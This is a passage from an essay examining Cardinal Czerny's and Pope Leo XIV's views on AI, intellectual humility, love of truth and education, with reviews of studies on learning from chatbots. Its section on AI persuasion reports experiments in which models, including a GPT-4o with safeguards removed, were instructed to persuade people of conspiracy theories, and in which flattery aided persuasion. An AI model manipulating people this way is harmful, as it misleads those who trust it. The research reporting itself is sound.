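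The fourth premise assumes that formation works, but that is an empirical question. Anderson and Wood's findings suggest that how teachers approach it matters. Telling students they are in chains could leave them less confident that they can put down the phone than showing them how habits form.

The argument therefore supports a more modest conclusion, that formation can protect people from some kinds of manipulation. Formation does not directly help people in worse trouble. Teaching every student at the Lateran to use a phone wisely would not free the man in a Myanmar scam compound or raise the wages of the moderator in Nairobi.

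Czerny could reply that captives and moderators need other people to act for them, and that people rarely act on a wrong they have made no effort to learn about. In 1791 and 1792, hundreds of thousands of Britons gave up slave-grown sugar or signed petitions against the slave trade. What they had learned helped create the pressure under which Parliament banned the trade in 1807, though it did not free anyone by itself.

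This is a good reply, though it makes education a slow and indirect remedy. It also works only if students learn who labels the data and who is locked in the compounds. A course on intellectual humility that left this out might make students more careful users of chatbots, but it would give them no particular reason to help anyone else. Leo does not rely on education alone either. Gioino reports that he asked the legislators in August for strong laws, independent oversight and a political system that accepts its responsibilities, as well as "informed users".

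## Intellectual humility and answers from machines

Czerny's first theme at the Lateran rests on the testable claim that reading a machine's summary makes people think they have mastered a subject. If he has misdescribed the problem, intellectual humility may be the wrong response.

Czerny's remedy is slow work with other people. It also includes listening and the "integration of knowledge" from different fields, according to El Catolicismo. For instance, someone who wanted to understand the coltan trade would need some chemistry, economics and law, and would benefit from listening to a miner.

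The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), an earlier note on artificial and human intelligence, supports most of this. It says that human intelligence is more than acquiring facts, and that "we learn with others, and we learn through others". But it also says that AI excels at integrating data from a variety of fields. A chatbot could therefore help most with the part of Czerny's remedy that involves connecting fields, provided the student checks the connections it suggests.

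### What intellectual humility is

Roughly, intellectually humble people recognise the limits of their own knowledge and act accordingly. Philosophers disagree about what lies at the centre of this.

Dennis Whitcomb, Heather Battaly, Jason Baehr and Daniel Howard-Snyder argued in 2017 that humility means paying proper attention to one's intellectual limitations and *owning* them. Limitations include gaps in knowledge, a poor memory and biased habits of thought. To own a limitation, a person must believe she has it, be ready to admit it, care about it, and try to address it where she can. A student who knows he has read only a summary but doesn't care has noticed his limitation without owning it. One objection is that a person could own all her weaknesses and still exaggerate her strengths. The four philosophers can reply that a proper attitude to one's strengths is a separate virtue, but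 many people would hesitate to call such a person humble.

In *Intellectual Virtues* (2007), Robert Roberts and Jay Wood define humility as an unusually low concern for intellectual status. The humble person wants to know the truth so much that she hardly cares how clever she looks. A humble professor, for example, is pleased when a first-year student corrects her. This account explains why humility helps people learn, since humble people don't mind looking ignorant when they ask a basic question. But it doesn't rule out overconfidence, because a hermit with no interest in his reputation could still be far too sure of his own theories.

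The psychologist Peter Samuelson and the philosopher Ian Church prefer an account in which the humble person holds each belief about as firmly as its support deserves. This account rules out excessive doubt as well as arrogance, but it has trouble with a chess champion who correctly believes that she is nearly always right and sneers at everyone else.

Czerny's complaint is about accuracy, because the person he describes thinks he knows more than he does. His remedy also needs the other two accounts, because people who know a summary is thin will read further only if they care about what it leaves out and don't mind looking ignorant while they learn it. For his purposes, a good definition of intellectual humility is judging the limits of your knowledge accurately and acting on that judgement because you want the truth.

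Intellectual humility is different from self-doubt. Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong date for a treaty that a student has in front of her. If she drops her own answer because the chatbot sounds sure, she is underrating good evidence, which humility doesn't require.

Humility also differs from deference, which means accepting someone else's judgement in place of one's own. A humble person defers to a surgeon about an operation, but people may also defer out of laziness or fear.

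Open-mindedness, the willingness to take other views seriously, is closer to humility, and the two often go together. But a judge who listened carefully to every side while greatly overrating his ability to decide between them would be open-minded without being humble.

### How psychologists measure it

Most studies measure intellectual humility with questionnaires. Mark Leary and colleagues published a six-item scale in 2017 on which people report, for example, whether they question their own opinions because they could be wrong. Elizabeth Krumrei-Mancuso and Steven Rouse's 2016 scale has 22 items in four groups: keeping one's ego out of disagreements, openness to changing one's mind, respect for other people's views, and lack of overconfidence. Megan Haggard and colleagues based another scale, from 2018, on the idea of owning one's limitations.

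An arrogant man may sincerely report that he is humble. To avoid relying on his own report, psychologists can ask his friends, or include invented terms in a list and see whether he claims to know them.

They can also compare confidence with performance. If a student says she is 90 per cent sure of each of 20 answers, she should get about 18 right. If she gets 12, her confidence is 30 percentage points too high. Psychologists call this comparison calibration. It suits Czerny's claim best, though it captures only part of intellectual humility.

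### Do people learn less from AI summaries?

Shiri Melumad of the University of Pennsylvania and Jin Ho Yun compared AI summaries with web search in seven experiments with 10,462 participants, reported in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*. Hedrih (2026) describes several of them in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*. In one, 1,104 people used either Google or ChatGPT to learn about planting a vegetable garden, then had to advise a friend on it. In another, 1,979 people received the same information as either a series of linked websites or a single summary.

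People who read AI summaries spent less time learning and put less thought into their advice, which was shorter and varied less from person to person. Another 1,501 people judged some of the advice without knowing where it came from. They found the advice based on AI less helpful and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it, according to infoDOCKET (2025). Adding links to the summaries did not solve the problem. Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it's shallow* reports that only about one person in four clicked on one.

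This fits Czerny's view that understanding takes effort. But the participants were paid volunteers who were not planting a garden themselves, and the researchers judged their learning mainly by the advice they wrote.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a more favourable result using a knowledge test. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. Half could use AI, and everyone then took a test without it. The AI group scored 7.2 percentage points above the control group's 56.3 per cent. A week later, the AI group was still 3.9 points ahead and wrote better essays unaided.

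Time spent learning probably explains much of the difference between the two projects' results. Melumad and Yun's participants could stop when they felt ready, and those with summaries stopped sooner. Contractor and Reyes' two groups spent the same time learning on average, but the AI users shifted some of that time from writing to reading and searching. A summary seems to do little harm to someone who keeps working after reading it.

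### Do they think they have learned more than they have?

People can learn less without being deceived about how much they have learned. In Melumad and Yun's experiments, people who read summaries reported learning fewer new things than those who searched the web, so they seem to have noticed that their knowledge was thin. Contractor and Reyes found that AI access raised students' test scores but not their own ratings of how much they knew. Students who had used AI were also nearly right about how much it had improved scores, while those who had not used it guessed too high.

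Other studies support Czerny. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a trial in Turkish high schools in which some pupils practised mathematics with an unrestricted version of GPT-4. These pupils solved more practice problems but did 17 per cent worse than the control group in an exam without AI, and they did not think they had learned less. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes a similar study of undergraduates, in which ChatGPT users reported feeling more engaged but scored lower than students who used traditional methods.

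In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) asked 85 participants, mostly students, to learn a concept and solve a logic puzzle with one of four chatbots. Users of the ordinary chatbot rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 out of 5, but their explanations averaged 1.90 out of 3 when a researcher graded them. On the puzzle they scored 1.40 out of 4. This gap between confidence and understanding is close to what Czerny describes. But each group had only about 21 people, and every group used AI, so the experiment cannot show that a chatbot makes students more overconfident than a textbook does.

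Fluent writing may be part of the cause. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports an experiment by Mark Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants. Longer AI explanations made people more confident in the AI's answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

People overrated their understanding long before chatbots. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) recounts Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil's finding that people think they know how a zip or a bicycle works until someone asks them to explain it. In 2015 Matthew Fisher and colleagues showed that searching the web for explanations also led people to overrate what they knew, even on unrelated subjects. Czerny's preferred alternatives to a machine's summary may therefore also leave people overrating their understanding.

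Czerny is probably right that many people learn too little from summaries. There is much weaker evidence that summaries in particular make people feel they have mastered a subject. This illusion of mastery is clearest when AI does a task the student was supposed to practise.

### AI in classrooms

Trials in schools and universities last longer than laboratory experiments and measure something parents care about. Three from 2026 point in different directions.

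Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 pupils in 12 schools in Sierra Leone. In half the mathematics classes, teachers used Google's AI tutor for about two lessons a week over eight weeks. The teacher introduced the topic, pupils worked with the tutor in pairs, and the class then discussed what they had learned. Scores in these classes rose by 0.258 standard deviations relative to ordinary lessons, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true effect could be very small or quite large. Google was testing its own product, but an outside firm wrote and scored the tests without knowing which pupils had used it. Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained most.

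*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed pupils in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. Those in the treatment group used Khan Academy, a website for practising mathematics, with an AI tutor that asked guiding questions and withheld answers. They gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about what earlier research would predict from Khan Academy without the tutor. Most pupils hardly used the tutor. The median pupil sent it a message in only 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and only 14.5 per cent of all messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that a keen student could use the tutor well, but "most students don't use it that way".

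*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, October 2026) studied 30 instructors' classes at an American university, comparing sections of the same course. Access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

Students do not always do worse with AI. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain of 0.32 standard deviations among 7,200 students in 55 classes, on assessments that they could not pass by using AI. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on material for the GRE, an admissions test for postgraduate study. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), English pupils who revised science with an AI tutor for four weeks gained about 0.33 standard deviations, although 31 per cent of the participants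 dropped out.

What separates the good results from the bad ones seems to be who does the thinking. In Sierra Leone, pupils were trying to build their understanding or skills in 91 per cent of conversations and mainly wanted an answer in 5 per cent. Bastani and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4 limited to giving hints avoided the harm that the unrestricted version did. In Contractor and Reyes' experiment, students who had AI write for them submitted better essays at first, but lost that advantage when they wrote unaided a week later. (They chose how to use the AI, and probably fewer than ten of them used it mainly in this way, so this comparison is weak evidence by itself.)

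A tutor that withholds answers is not enough, as the Tennessee case shows. Pupils also have to ask it questions, which means recognising that they are stuck and being willing to admit it. Intellectual humility might have helped some of the Tennessee pupils, though others may have been bored. In Sierra Leone, the teacher's lesson plan made the tutor hard to ignore.

Marks can hide the problem from teachers too. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), researchers randomly gave 75 of the 153 students in a university course on mathematical proofs early access to an AI assistant. Those students' homework scores rose by 2.56 points. On the midterm exam, taken without AI, they averaged 69.95 and the others averaged 71.52, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A student who judged his progress by his homework would have had good reason to think he was improving.

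*The calculator analogy*, an article on the virtues people need in using AI, notes that four large reviews from 2025 found mostly positive effects on learning. One of them found smaller and more fragile effects on students' autonomy than on their knowledge and skills. Czerny cares about autonomy as well as knowledge and skills, and an algebra exam does not measure autonomy.

### How often the machines are wrong

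Czerny mentioned errors in passing, but how much a student should trust a summary depends greatly on how often errors occur. Error rates vary widely, even among the leading models.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess when they cannot answer a hard factual question correctly. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), it reported a rate of 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. A month earlier, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, it reported 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

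These figures are shares of the questions that a model can't answer correctly, not of all the answers it gives. Suppose two models each know the answers to 80 questions out of 100. On the other 20, a model that guesses 59 per cent of the time and otherwise admits that it doesn't know gives about 12 wrong answers, while one that guesses 4 per cent of the time gives about one. About 13 per cent of the answers the first model gives would then be wrong, compared with about 1 per cent for the second.

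Summarising supplied sources should be easier for an AI model than answering hard questions from memory, but the summaries still contain mistakes. Hedrih's publisher, the psychology news site PsyPost, has reported a study which found that more than 10 per cent of the factual claims in Google's AI search summaries were not supported by the cited sources. Some of those claims may still be true, but readers could not tell from the citations.

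### When the machine is right more often than the teacher

Errors give a student a reason to be careful, but she makes errors too. Suppose she answers 70 per cent of true-or-false questions correctly, her teacher answers 80 per cent and her AI answers 90 per cent. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent. Over 100 questions, the student and the AI would on average compare as follows:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
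|---|---|---|
| **Student right** | 63 | 7 |
| **Student wrong** | 27 | 3 |

The student and the AI disagree on 34 questions, and the AI is right on 27 of those. The student gets 70 right if she always sticks to her own answer and 90 if she always follows the AI. Bringing in the teacher hardly helps. The student and teacher together would contradict the AI on about 11 questions and be right on 5.6 of them and wrong on 5.4, so a majority vote among the three would score 90.2.

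On the accurate-confidence account, it is humble to trust this AI and arrogant to overrule it on a hunch. Many people may need this advice. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports an experiment on decisions made with AI in which participants rated their confidence in their own answers at 4.21 out of 5 and in the AI's at 3.41. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* cites a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their own ability tended to reject AI advice that they should have accepted. Czerny presents humility as protection against believing machines too easily, but for some people it would mean believing them more.

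An average of 90 per cent can hide big differences between subjects. The AI might get 98 per cent of 80 textbook questions right but only 58 per cent of 20 questions about the student's own town, on which she scores 75 per cent. If she follows the AI on the textbook questions and herself on the local ones, she gets about 93 right. Knowing where the machine is weak helps her far more than a vote with her teacher did. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* makes the general point that using advice well requires people to judge both their own competence and the adviser's accurately. Humility therefore requires the student to know her strengths as well as her weaknesses.

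All of this counts only true beliefs. A student who copies 90 correct answers may not understand any of them. The philosopher Alison Hills describes understanding why something is true as a set of abilities, such as explaining it in one's own words and working out what would follow if the facts were different. A chatbot can tell a student that *x* is 4, but if she understands the equation, she can also solve it when one of the numbers changes. Nobody can simply give her this ability as they can give her an answer, although a good explanation makes it easier to acquire.

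Whether trust is humble or lazy therefore depends on what the person is trying to achieve. A patient who asks whether two medicines are safe together needs a true answer, and she would be foolish to insist on deriving it herself. A medical student with the same question needs to know why, partly so that she will notice when an AI has used the wrong patient's weight. If she copies the answer into her coursework, she is being lazy even if the AI is never wrong, because the coursework is meant to build her own abilities.

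Even if AI is always available and always better, someone has to decide which questions to ask and notice when an answer doesn't fit the situation, and both take understanding. For many subjects, it is still fair to ask why a person should bother to learn them, since most people use a telephone without understanding transistors and are no worse off. Czerny gives another reason to seek understanding. He told his students that their dignity lies in being able to know the truth, and on that view understanding is still valuable when a machine is better.

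A useful compromise is to try first and ask the AI afterwards. In the example above, when the student and the AI agree, they are right about 95 per cent of the time, but when they disagree, the AI is right only 79 per cent of the time. By comparing her answers with the AI's, she can see which 34 questions deserve a closer look, and she also gets the practice.

### Can anyone teach humility?

Warnings are the easiest method, but they don't seem to work very well. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), an experiment with 500 participants, information about the risks of using AI for health questions lowered people's trust in it but did not make them more confident about deciding when to rely on it. Participants who knew less about AI tended to lose more trust without gaining that confidence. Telling students that summaries may contain errors could have the same effect, leaving them warier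 but no better at finding the errors.

People do not reliably learn from experience either. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports three studies with 2,691 participants. After using a chatbot for simple tasks, people estimated the time it saved less accurately than before, and they went on to use it more often.

Some psychological interventions have done better. Tenelle Porter and colleagues found that people who read about the benefits of admitting what they don't know became more willing to work at a subject they had just failed. Igor Grossmann and colleagues asked people to keep a diary about the day's most important event, and had some of them write about themselves in the third person. In two experiments with 555 participants in total, the third-person writers became wiser in how they reasoned about conflicts in their own lives, including in recognising the limits of their knowledge.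 The longer experiment lasted a month. Neither project shows that the effects last for years or carry over to checking a chatbot's answers.

Accurate confidence may be the easiest part of intellectual humility to train, because students can see their mistakes. In a large forecasting tournament that the American intelligence agencies funded, less than an hour of training in probability improved volunteers' accuracy by roughly 6 to 11 per cent over the following year. A school could adapt the method by having pupils write down an answer and how sure they are of it before they consult an AI, and by keeping score for a term. A pupil who was "90 per cent sure" of 50 answers but got only 30 right would see that he was overconfident, which a lecture on humility could not easily teach him.

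Asking for explanations also helps, as Rozenblit and Keil's study of zips and bicycles suggests. Eleftheriou and colleagues found that confidence matched knowledge most closely among students whose chatbot built its help around explanations from an imagined future self. These students rated their understanding of the concept at 4.32 out of 5, slightly lower than users of the ordinary chatbot did, but scored higher on it, at 2.36 out of 3. Students whose chatbot gave guided hints did best on the harder puzzle.

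*What's Old Is New* (2026) comes closest to testing Czerny's own remedy. It reports that students learned more with small-group tutorials in a ten-week university course on probability. Students in the tutorials still handed in written homework, but their homework grade depended entirely on how they performed in the tutorial. They could use AI to prepare, but had to speak for themselves when the group met. The other students handed in homework for marks and could attend optional problem classes. Some skipped these classes, so the tutorial students may have learned more partly because they spent more hours studying.

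Tutorials give students several of the things Czerny asks for, including time, effort and other people to listen to, but they can be expensive. Oreopoulos and Low put the cost of the Tennessee programme at about $15 per pupil per year, while intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars. Small groups reduce the cost of tutoring, but a school that takes Czerny's advice will still have to find teachers.

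## Love of truth and the desire for peace

Intellectual humility, as defined in the previous section, depends on wanting the truth. Czerny's second concept is this desire for truth. His third, the desire for peace, is about what people then do with their knowledge.

"We were created to know the truth and love the good," Czerny told his audience, as El Catolicismo reports. He called this desire a universal principle that sustains civilisation, and contrasted it with an algorithm. According to the Vatican's *Antiqua et nova*, most current AI systems find patterns in large datasets and make predictions from them, relying more on statistical inference than on logical deduction. A developer can optimise such a system for accuracy, flattery or sales. The system therefore isn't much help in finding the truth unless somebody wants to find it. Czerny may also believe that no machine could ever want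 anything, but his advice to students doesn't depend on that.

### Curiosity, and wanting to be right

Love of truth is a settled desire to know what is true for its own sake, not for advantage. The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas treated the desire to know as an appetite that, like hunger, can go wrong. In his *Summa Theologiae*, studiousness is the virtue that governs this desire. It restrains people who pursue every kind of knowledge and encourages people who would rather avoid the effort.

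The opposing vice is curiosity, a word Aquinas uses more harshly than most people do now. He thinks that knowing the truth is good in itself but that people can want it in the wrong way. Some study to feel superior or to do harm. Others neglect what they ought to learn for something less useful, or consult sources they should avoid, such as demons. Still others study created things without relating them to God, or attempt questions beyond their ability and fall into error.

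An atheist could accept most of this list. A medical student who spends the night before an anatomy exam asking a chatbot about celebrity divorces shows curiosity in Aquinas's sense. Aquinas's warning about hard questions is too cautious as a general rule, since it would discourage people from starting a doctorate, but it is sound advice for someone planning to treat their own illness.

In *Virtues of the Mind* (1996), the American philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that an intellectual virtue combines a motive, such as the desire for true beliefs, with reliable success in reaching its goal. A man who studies photographs for proof that NASA faked the moon landings may want the truth as sincerely as any astronomer, but he lacks the virtue because his way of looking for it doesn't work. For Czerny's programme, this means that schools teaching love of truth also have to teach pupils how to check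 things.

Love of truth is easy to confuse with wanting to be right, because the two lead to the same behaviour until the evidence contradicts what a person believes. In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates says he would rather be refuted than refute someone else, since it is better to escape a false belief than to free another person from one. Few people are like this, so a more realistic sign of love of truth is checking a claim that helps one's own side as carefully as one that hurts it.

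### Ulysses and his crew

The line Czerny quoted from Dante, that human beings were not made to live like brutes, has an awkward speaker in Ulysses, whom Dante meets among the false counsellors in the eighth circle of hell (*Inferno*, canto 26). Ulysses says that neither affection for his son, nor duty to his old father, nor the love he owed his wife could overcome his longing to know the world. When he and his ageing crew reached the Pillars of Hercules, the limit for sailors, he gave a short speech containing the line. He boasts that it made the men so eager that he could hardly have held them back. They sailed on for five months, until a whirlwind sank the ship and drowned them all.

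Scholars disagree about whether the speech is itself one of Ulysses's sins. Virgil, Dante's guide, mentions only earlier tricks, including the wooden horse at Troy. Either way, the speech is skillful manipulation. Ulysses flatters tired men by reminding them of their noble origin, and presents an optional and probably fatal trip as their duty as human beings.

This complicates Czerny's use of the line. If Czerny is right about human nature, Ulysses tells his crew the truth and uses it to lead them to their deaths. A manipulator can therefore use an appeal to the love of truth as effectively as any other appeal.

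The context also helps Czerny, because he pairs knowing the truth with loving the good. Ulysses pairs virtue with knowledge in his speech, but he has abandoned his family to go exploring, which Aquinas would probably have called curiosity. Dante, by contrast, resolves near the start of the canto to restrain his own talent so that virtue always guides it. Students would learn more from the quotation if their teacher told them who was speaking.

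Primo Levi's *If This Is a Man* (1947) gives another reason to keep the line. Levi describes trying to recite the canto to a fellow slave labourer at Auschwitz. When he reached these words, he forgot for a moment who and where he was. Though literally enslaved, he found in them the dignity that Czerny wants students to find. The poem gave him a moment of inner freedom, but he was still a captive, and the two prisoners then joined the queue for soup.

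### What Bacon meant by power

Bacon's remark that "knowledge is power", which Czerny cited, was originally about God. In a short Latin piece on heresies, published in 1597, Bacon criticised people who thought God's knowledge extended further than God's power, and added in brackets that knowledge is itself a power. He came closer to the modern sense in *Novum Organum* (1620), where he wrote that human knowledge and human power coincide, because people who don't know a cause cannot produce its effect. He meant power over nature, such as being able to cure a disease.

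Bacon's view of knowledge gives propagandists little support. In *The Advancement of Learning* (1605), he complained that people treat knowledge as "a shop for profit or sale" or as a fort for "strife and contention", when its purpose is to glorify God and relieve human suffering. Czerny makes almost the same complaint, though he worries especially about "ideological wars", in which propagandists simplify reality to exploit it.

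The Church has a different objection to Bacon, which Benedict XVI set out in *Spe Salvi* (2007). He argued that Bacon's programme encouraged people to expect from science a redemption it cannot provide. Czerny could have made that point about AI. His actual reference to Bacon works better if the students take it as describing how people have misused Bacon's idea.

### Truth and democracy in the encyclical

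Czerny's statement that truth is a common good, and not the property of people with power or influence, comes almost word for word from paragraph 137 of *Magnifica Humanitas*. In Catholic teaching, a common good is something people need to flourish and can only secure together. If a town's river is poisoned, every resident benefits from knowing, and one person's knowledge takes nothing from anyone else's. But someone has to test the water, someone has to publish the result, and the residents need reason to trust them both.

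Leo describes the truth of facts in much this way in paragraph 132. It requires verification, comparison of sources and responsible argument, and depends on bonds of trust. He admits that disinformation is older than AI, but calls AI a powerful amplifier of it. In paragraph 134, he argues that democracy weakens when people stop asking what is true and settle for what seems useful. He cites Hannah Arendt's view that totalitarian regimes rule most easily over people who can no longer tell fact from fiction, whether or not they believe the ideology.

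In between, Leo turns abruptly in paragraph 133 to people who use their wealth and technology to influence what others believe about "the meaning of existence, the family and even God". He wants people to recognise universal moral truths that come before any individual's choice. The river example does little to support this part of the argument, because no laboratory test can settle a dispute about the meaning of existence.

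His practical proposals mostly concern facts. He asks governments to make platforms more open about how they select content and to protect personal data. He wants stronger journalism and more forums where argument counts for more than instant reaction. He also says universities should teach students to connect different fields and verify facts.

### What Leo asks of schools

Leo thinks parents cannot resist the business models of the big platforms by themselves. In paragraph 142 he proposes an alliance of policy-makers, schools and families. Legislators would set age limits, hold companies accountable instead of leaving all supervision to parents, and protect children from sexual exploitation online. Schools and families would teach children to recognise manipulation.

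Leo identifies three challenges for schools. The first is unequal access, because many governments spend too little on education and families who can't afford it go without. The second is outdated teaching, so he wants schools to rethink curricula, buildings, assessment and the role of teachers, and to train teachers throughout their careers. The third is so much information that it crowds out research and reflection. He reports that educators worry people may "know many things" and still struggle to find direction in their lives.

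His most specific advice, in paragraph 140, is that education about AI should include deciding when not to use it. He fears that quick answers will take away the desire to ask questions, and borrows Plato's image of people striking ideas together like flints until understanding catches light. In paragraph 147, he adds that schools should offer the shared time for learning and trustworthy relationships that the digital world cannot provide by itself, rather than try to match its pace.

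This is a sensible programme, and the tutorials described in the previous section are a good example, but it lacks detail. Leo does not say which lessons should exclude AI or who would pay for retraining teachers. He also insists in paragraph 143 that parents have the right to choose an education that fits their convictions. This right protects families from a state that wants to impose its own version of the truth, but it also lets parents choose a school that will never challenge those convictions.

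### How well AI persuades

If knowledge has become an instrument of manipulation, chatbots are good at using it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments so far, in which 76,977 British adults each discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Most of the models had instructions to persuade people of a particular position. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

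When simply told to be persuasive, the models shifted opinion by an average of 8.3 points relative to a control group. Telling them to focus on facts and evidence raised the shift to 10.6 points, which was more than storytelling or moral appeals achieved. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. A month after one of the experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained.

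Overall, 81 per cent of the models' claims were accurate, but the accuracy of a March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78 per cent to 62 per cent when it was told to fill its arguments with information. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that an AI built for maximum persuasion would shift opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, but that nearly 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

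Models seem to persuade by making many claims, and a model that makes more claims also makes more mistakes. The experiments do not show that lies persuade better than the truth. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims and was no more persuasive.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested truth against falsehood more directly. Each of 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. The table shows the average change in belief, on a scale from 0 to 100, in three of the four experiments.

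| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

In the first two rows, truth has no clear advantage on average, although more people changed their minds by a very large amount when the model argued against the theory. In both experiments, participants also rated the model that misled them as more collaborative and its arguments as stronger. When a second conversation corrected the false claims from the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. GPT-5.2, a newer model, almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories.

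These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to use AI to correct false beliefs. They fit a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, in which a conversation with GPT-4 reduced participants' belief in a conspiracy theory they had chosen by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted at least two months.

The last row of the table shows that even a model instructed to be accurate made people somewhat more likely to believe theories that were overwhelmingly false. A few of its claims were still untrue, but carefully selected true claims can also mislead. A short addition to the model's instructions produced the drop from 11.9 to 4.6 points, and a course in critical thinking is unlikely to achieve as much with so little effort. But education is still needed, because anyone who wants to deceive people can leave the addition out.

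*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to think that love of truth could help protect a student from such a machine. Participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser. Those who reported on a questionnaire that they enjoyed effortful thinking were best at resisting persuasion. Flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with a persuader's success. Enjoying hard thought is only part of loving the truth, however, and a correlation cannot show that teaching this enjoyment would make people harder to fool.

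The same experiments also show the limits of good character. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to follow a reliable AI 67 per cent of the time and an unreliable one only 21 per cent of the time. Without that feedback, a model that was always wrong still persuaded people 48 per cent of the time. A student who wants the truth may still have no way to find out that her AI adviser is unreliable. She depends on people who test AI models and publish the results, which is a strong practical argument for treating truth as a common good.

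Czerny and Leo both speak of the powerful as the ones who distort the truth. But Hackenburg and colleagues trained a small, freely available model to be as persuasive as a much larger commercial one, and a group with modest resources could do the same. All these experiments tested models on paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation. They do not show how often anyone manipulates people this way in ordinary life, where many would close the window.

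### Who is the Church to judge?

A sceptic may find it odd to hear this from a cardinal, and may ask why anyone should trust the Catholic Church to recognise manipulation. The Church kept an index of forbidden books for four centuries, condemned Galileo for saying that the earth moves, and concealed sexual abuse by its own priests. It claims authority over the truth in matters of faith and morals, and under certain conditions it regards the pope's teaching on them as infallible. It has a stake in what people believe, and it begins shaping their beliefs in childhood.

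One answer is that the truth of Czerny's argument doesn't depend on who makes it. If powerful people have no right to treat truth as their property, neither do bishops. Leo accepts part of this in paragraph 138 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, where he writes that Christian communities have not always pursued the facts honestly and thanks the journalists who exposed abuses in the Church. He adds that the Church must not wait for outsiders to force it to face uncomfortable truths.

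Catholics also distinguish between owning the truth and serving it. The Second Vatican Council taught in 1965 that the Church's teaching office is not above the word of God. The theologian Rowlands (2026), who spoke at the encyclical's launch, describes the truth on which Leo grounds freedom as personal, embodied and relational, so an office could hardly own it. But the same council said that only the teaching office can interpret God's word authoritatively, which to an outsider looks a lot like ownership.

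The objection therefore has some force against the Church's claims about doctrine, but much less against what Czerny asks of students in their dealings with chatbots and propaganda, where the Church claims no special expertise. The real test comes when a student's love of truth leads her to disagree with the Church. *Kard. Radcliffe* (Darmoros, 2026) reports that Cardinal Timothy Radcliffe, an English Dominican, calls certainty without searching fundamentalism, but also warns that questioning without fidelity to tradition easily leads to relativism. His view leaves her some room to disagree. Czerny told his students to let nobody deprive them of their right to know the truth, and if he meant it, that includes their professors at the Lateran.

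### Truth in a plural society

People also disagree about what is true, which would be a problem even for a Church with a spotless record. The American philosopher John Rawls argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that free people who reason in good faith will keep disagreeing about religion and the good life, because the evidence is complicated and their experiences differ. If he is right, a state that defended "the truth" would have to take sides, and "manipulation" could become a label for the other side's arguments.

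Leo rejects the most worrying version of this. He writes in paragraph 132 that truthful information does not come from centralised or automated control, and in paragraph 10 he treats a plurality of voices as a resource. But he gives Christians the role of guiding the common task towards God, and many of their fellow citizens would decline that guidance.

People who disagree about God can still agree about what counts as cheating. The British philosopher Bernard Williams observed in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002) that modern people distrust claims to possess the truth, yet hate being fooled. He thought any society needs the virtues of accuracy and sincerity. A Catholic and an atheist who argue about abortion can both object to a fake quotation, a hidden sponsor or a chatbot that invents a medical study, because they can identify the manipulation by its method without first settling who is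 right.

That covers the river, the fabricated evidence for a conspiracy theory and most of Leo's practical proposals, but not his universal moral truths. He is entitled to argue for those truths, and Catholic schools are entitled to teach them, but he can't expect a pluralist state to enforce them as it might enforce a rule against fraud. The Second Vatican Council came close to conceding this in its declaration on religious freedom, which says that truth can impose itself only by its own force.

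### Disarming heart, mind and life

Czerny's third concept takes its main phrase, "disarmament of heart, mind and life", from *Peace be with you all*, Leo XIV's (2025) message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2026. Leo hopes that people will begin this disarmament within themselves. John XXIII had already expressed the idea in 1963, when he wrote that nations would never abolish their weapons unless disarmament reached people's souls and drove out fear and the expectation of war.

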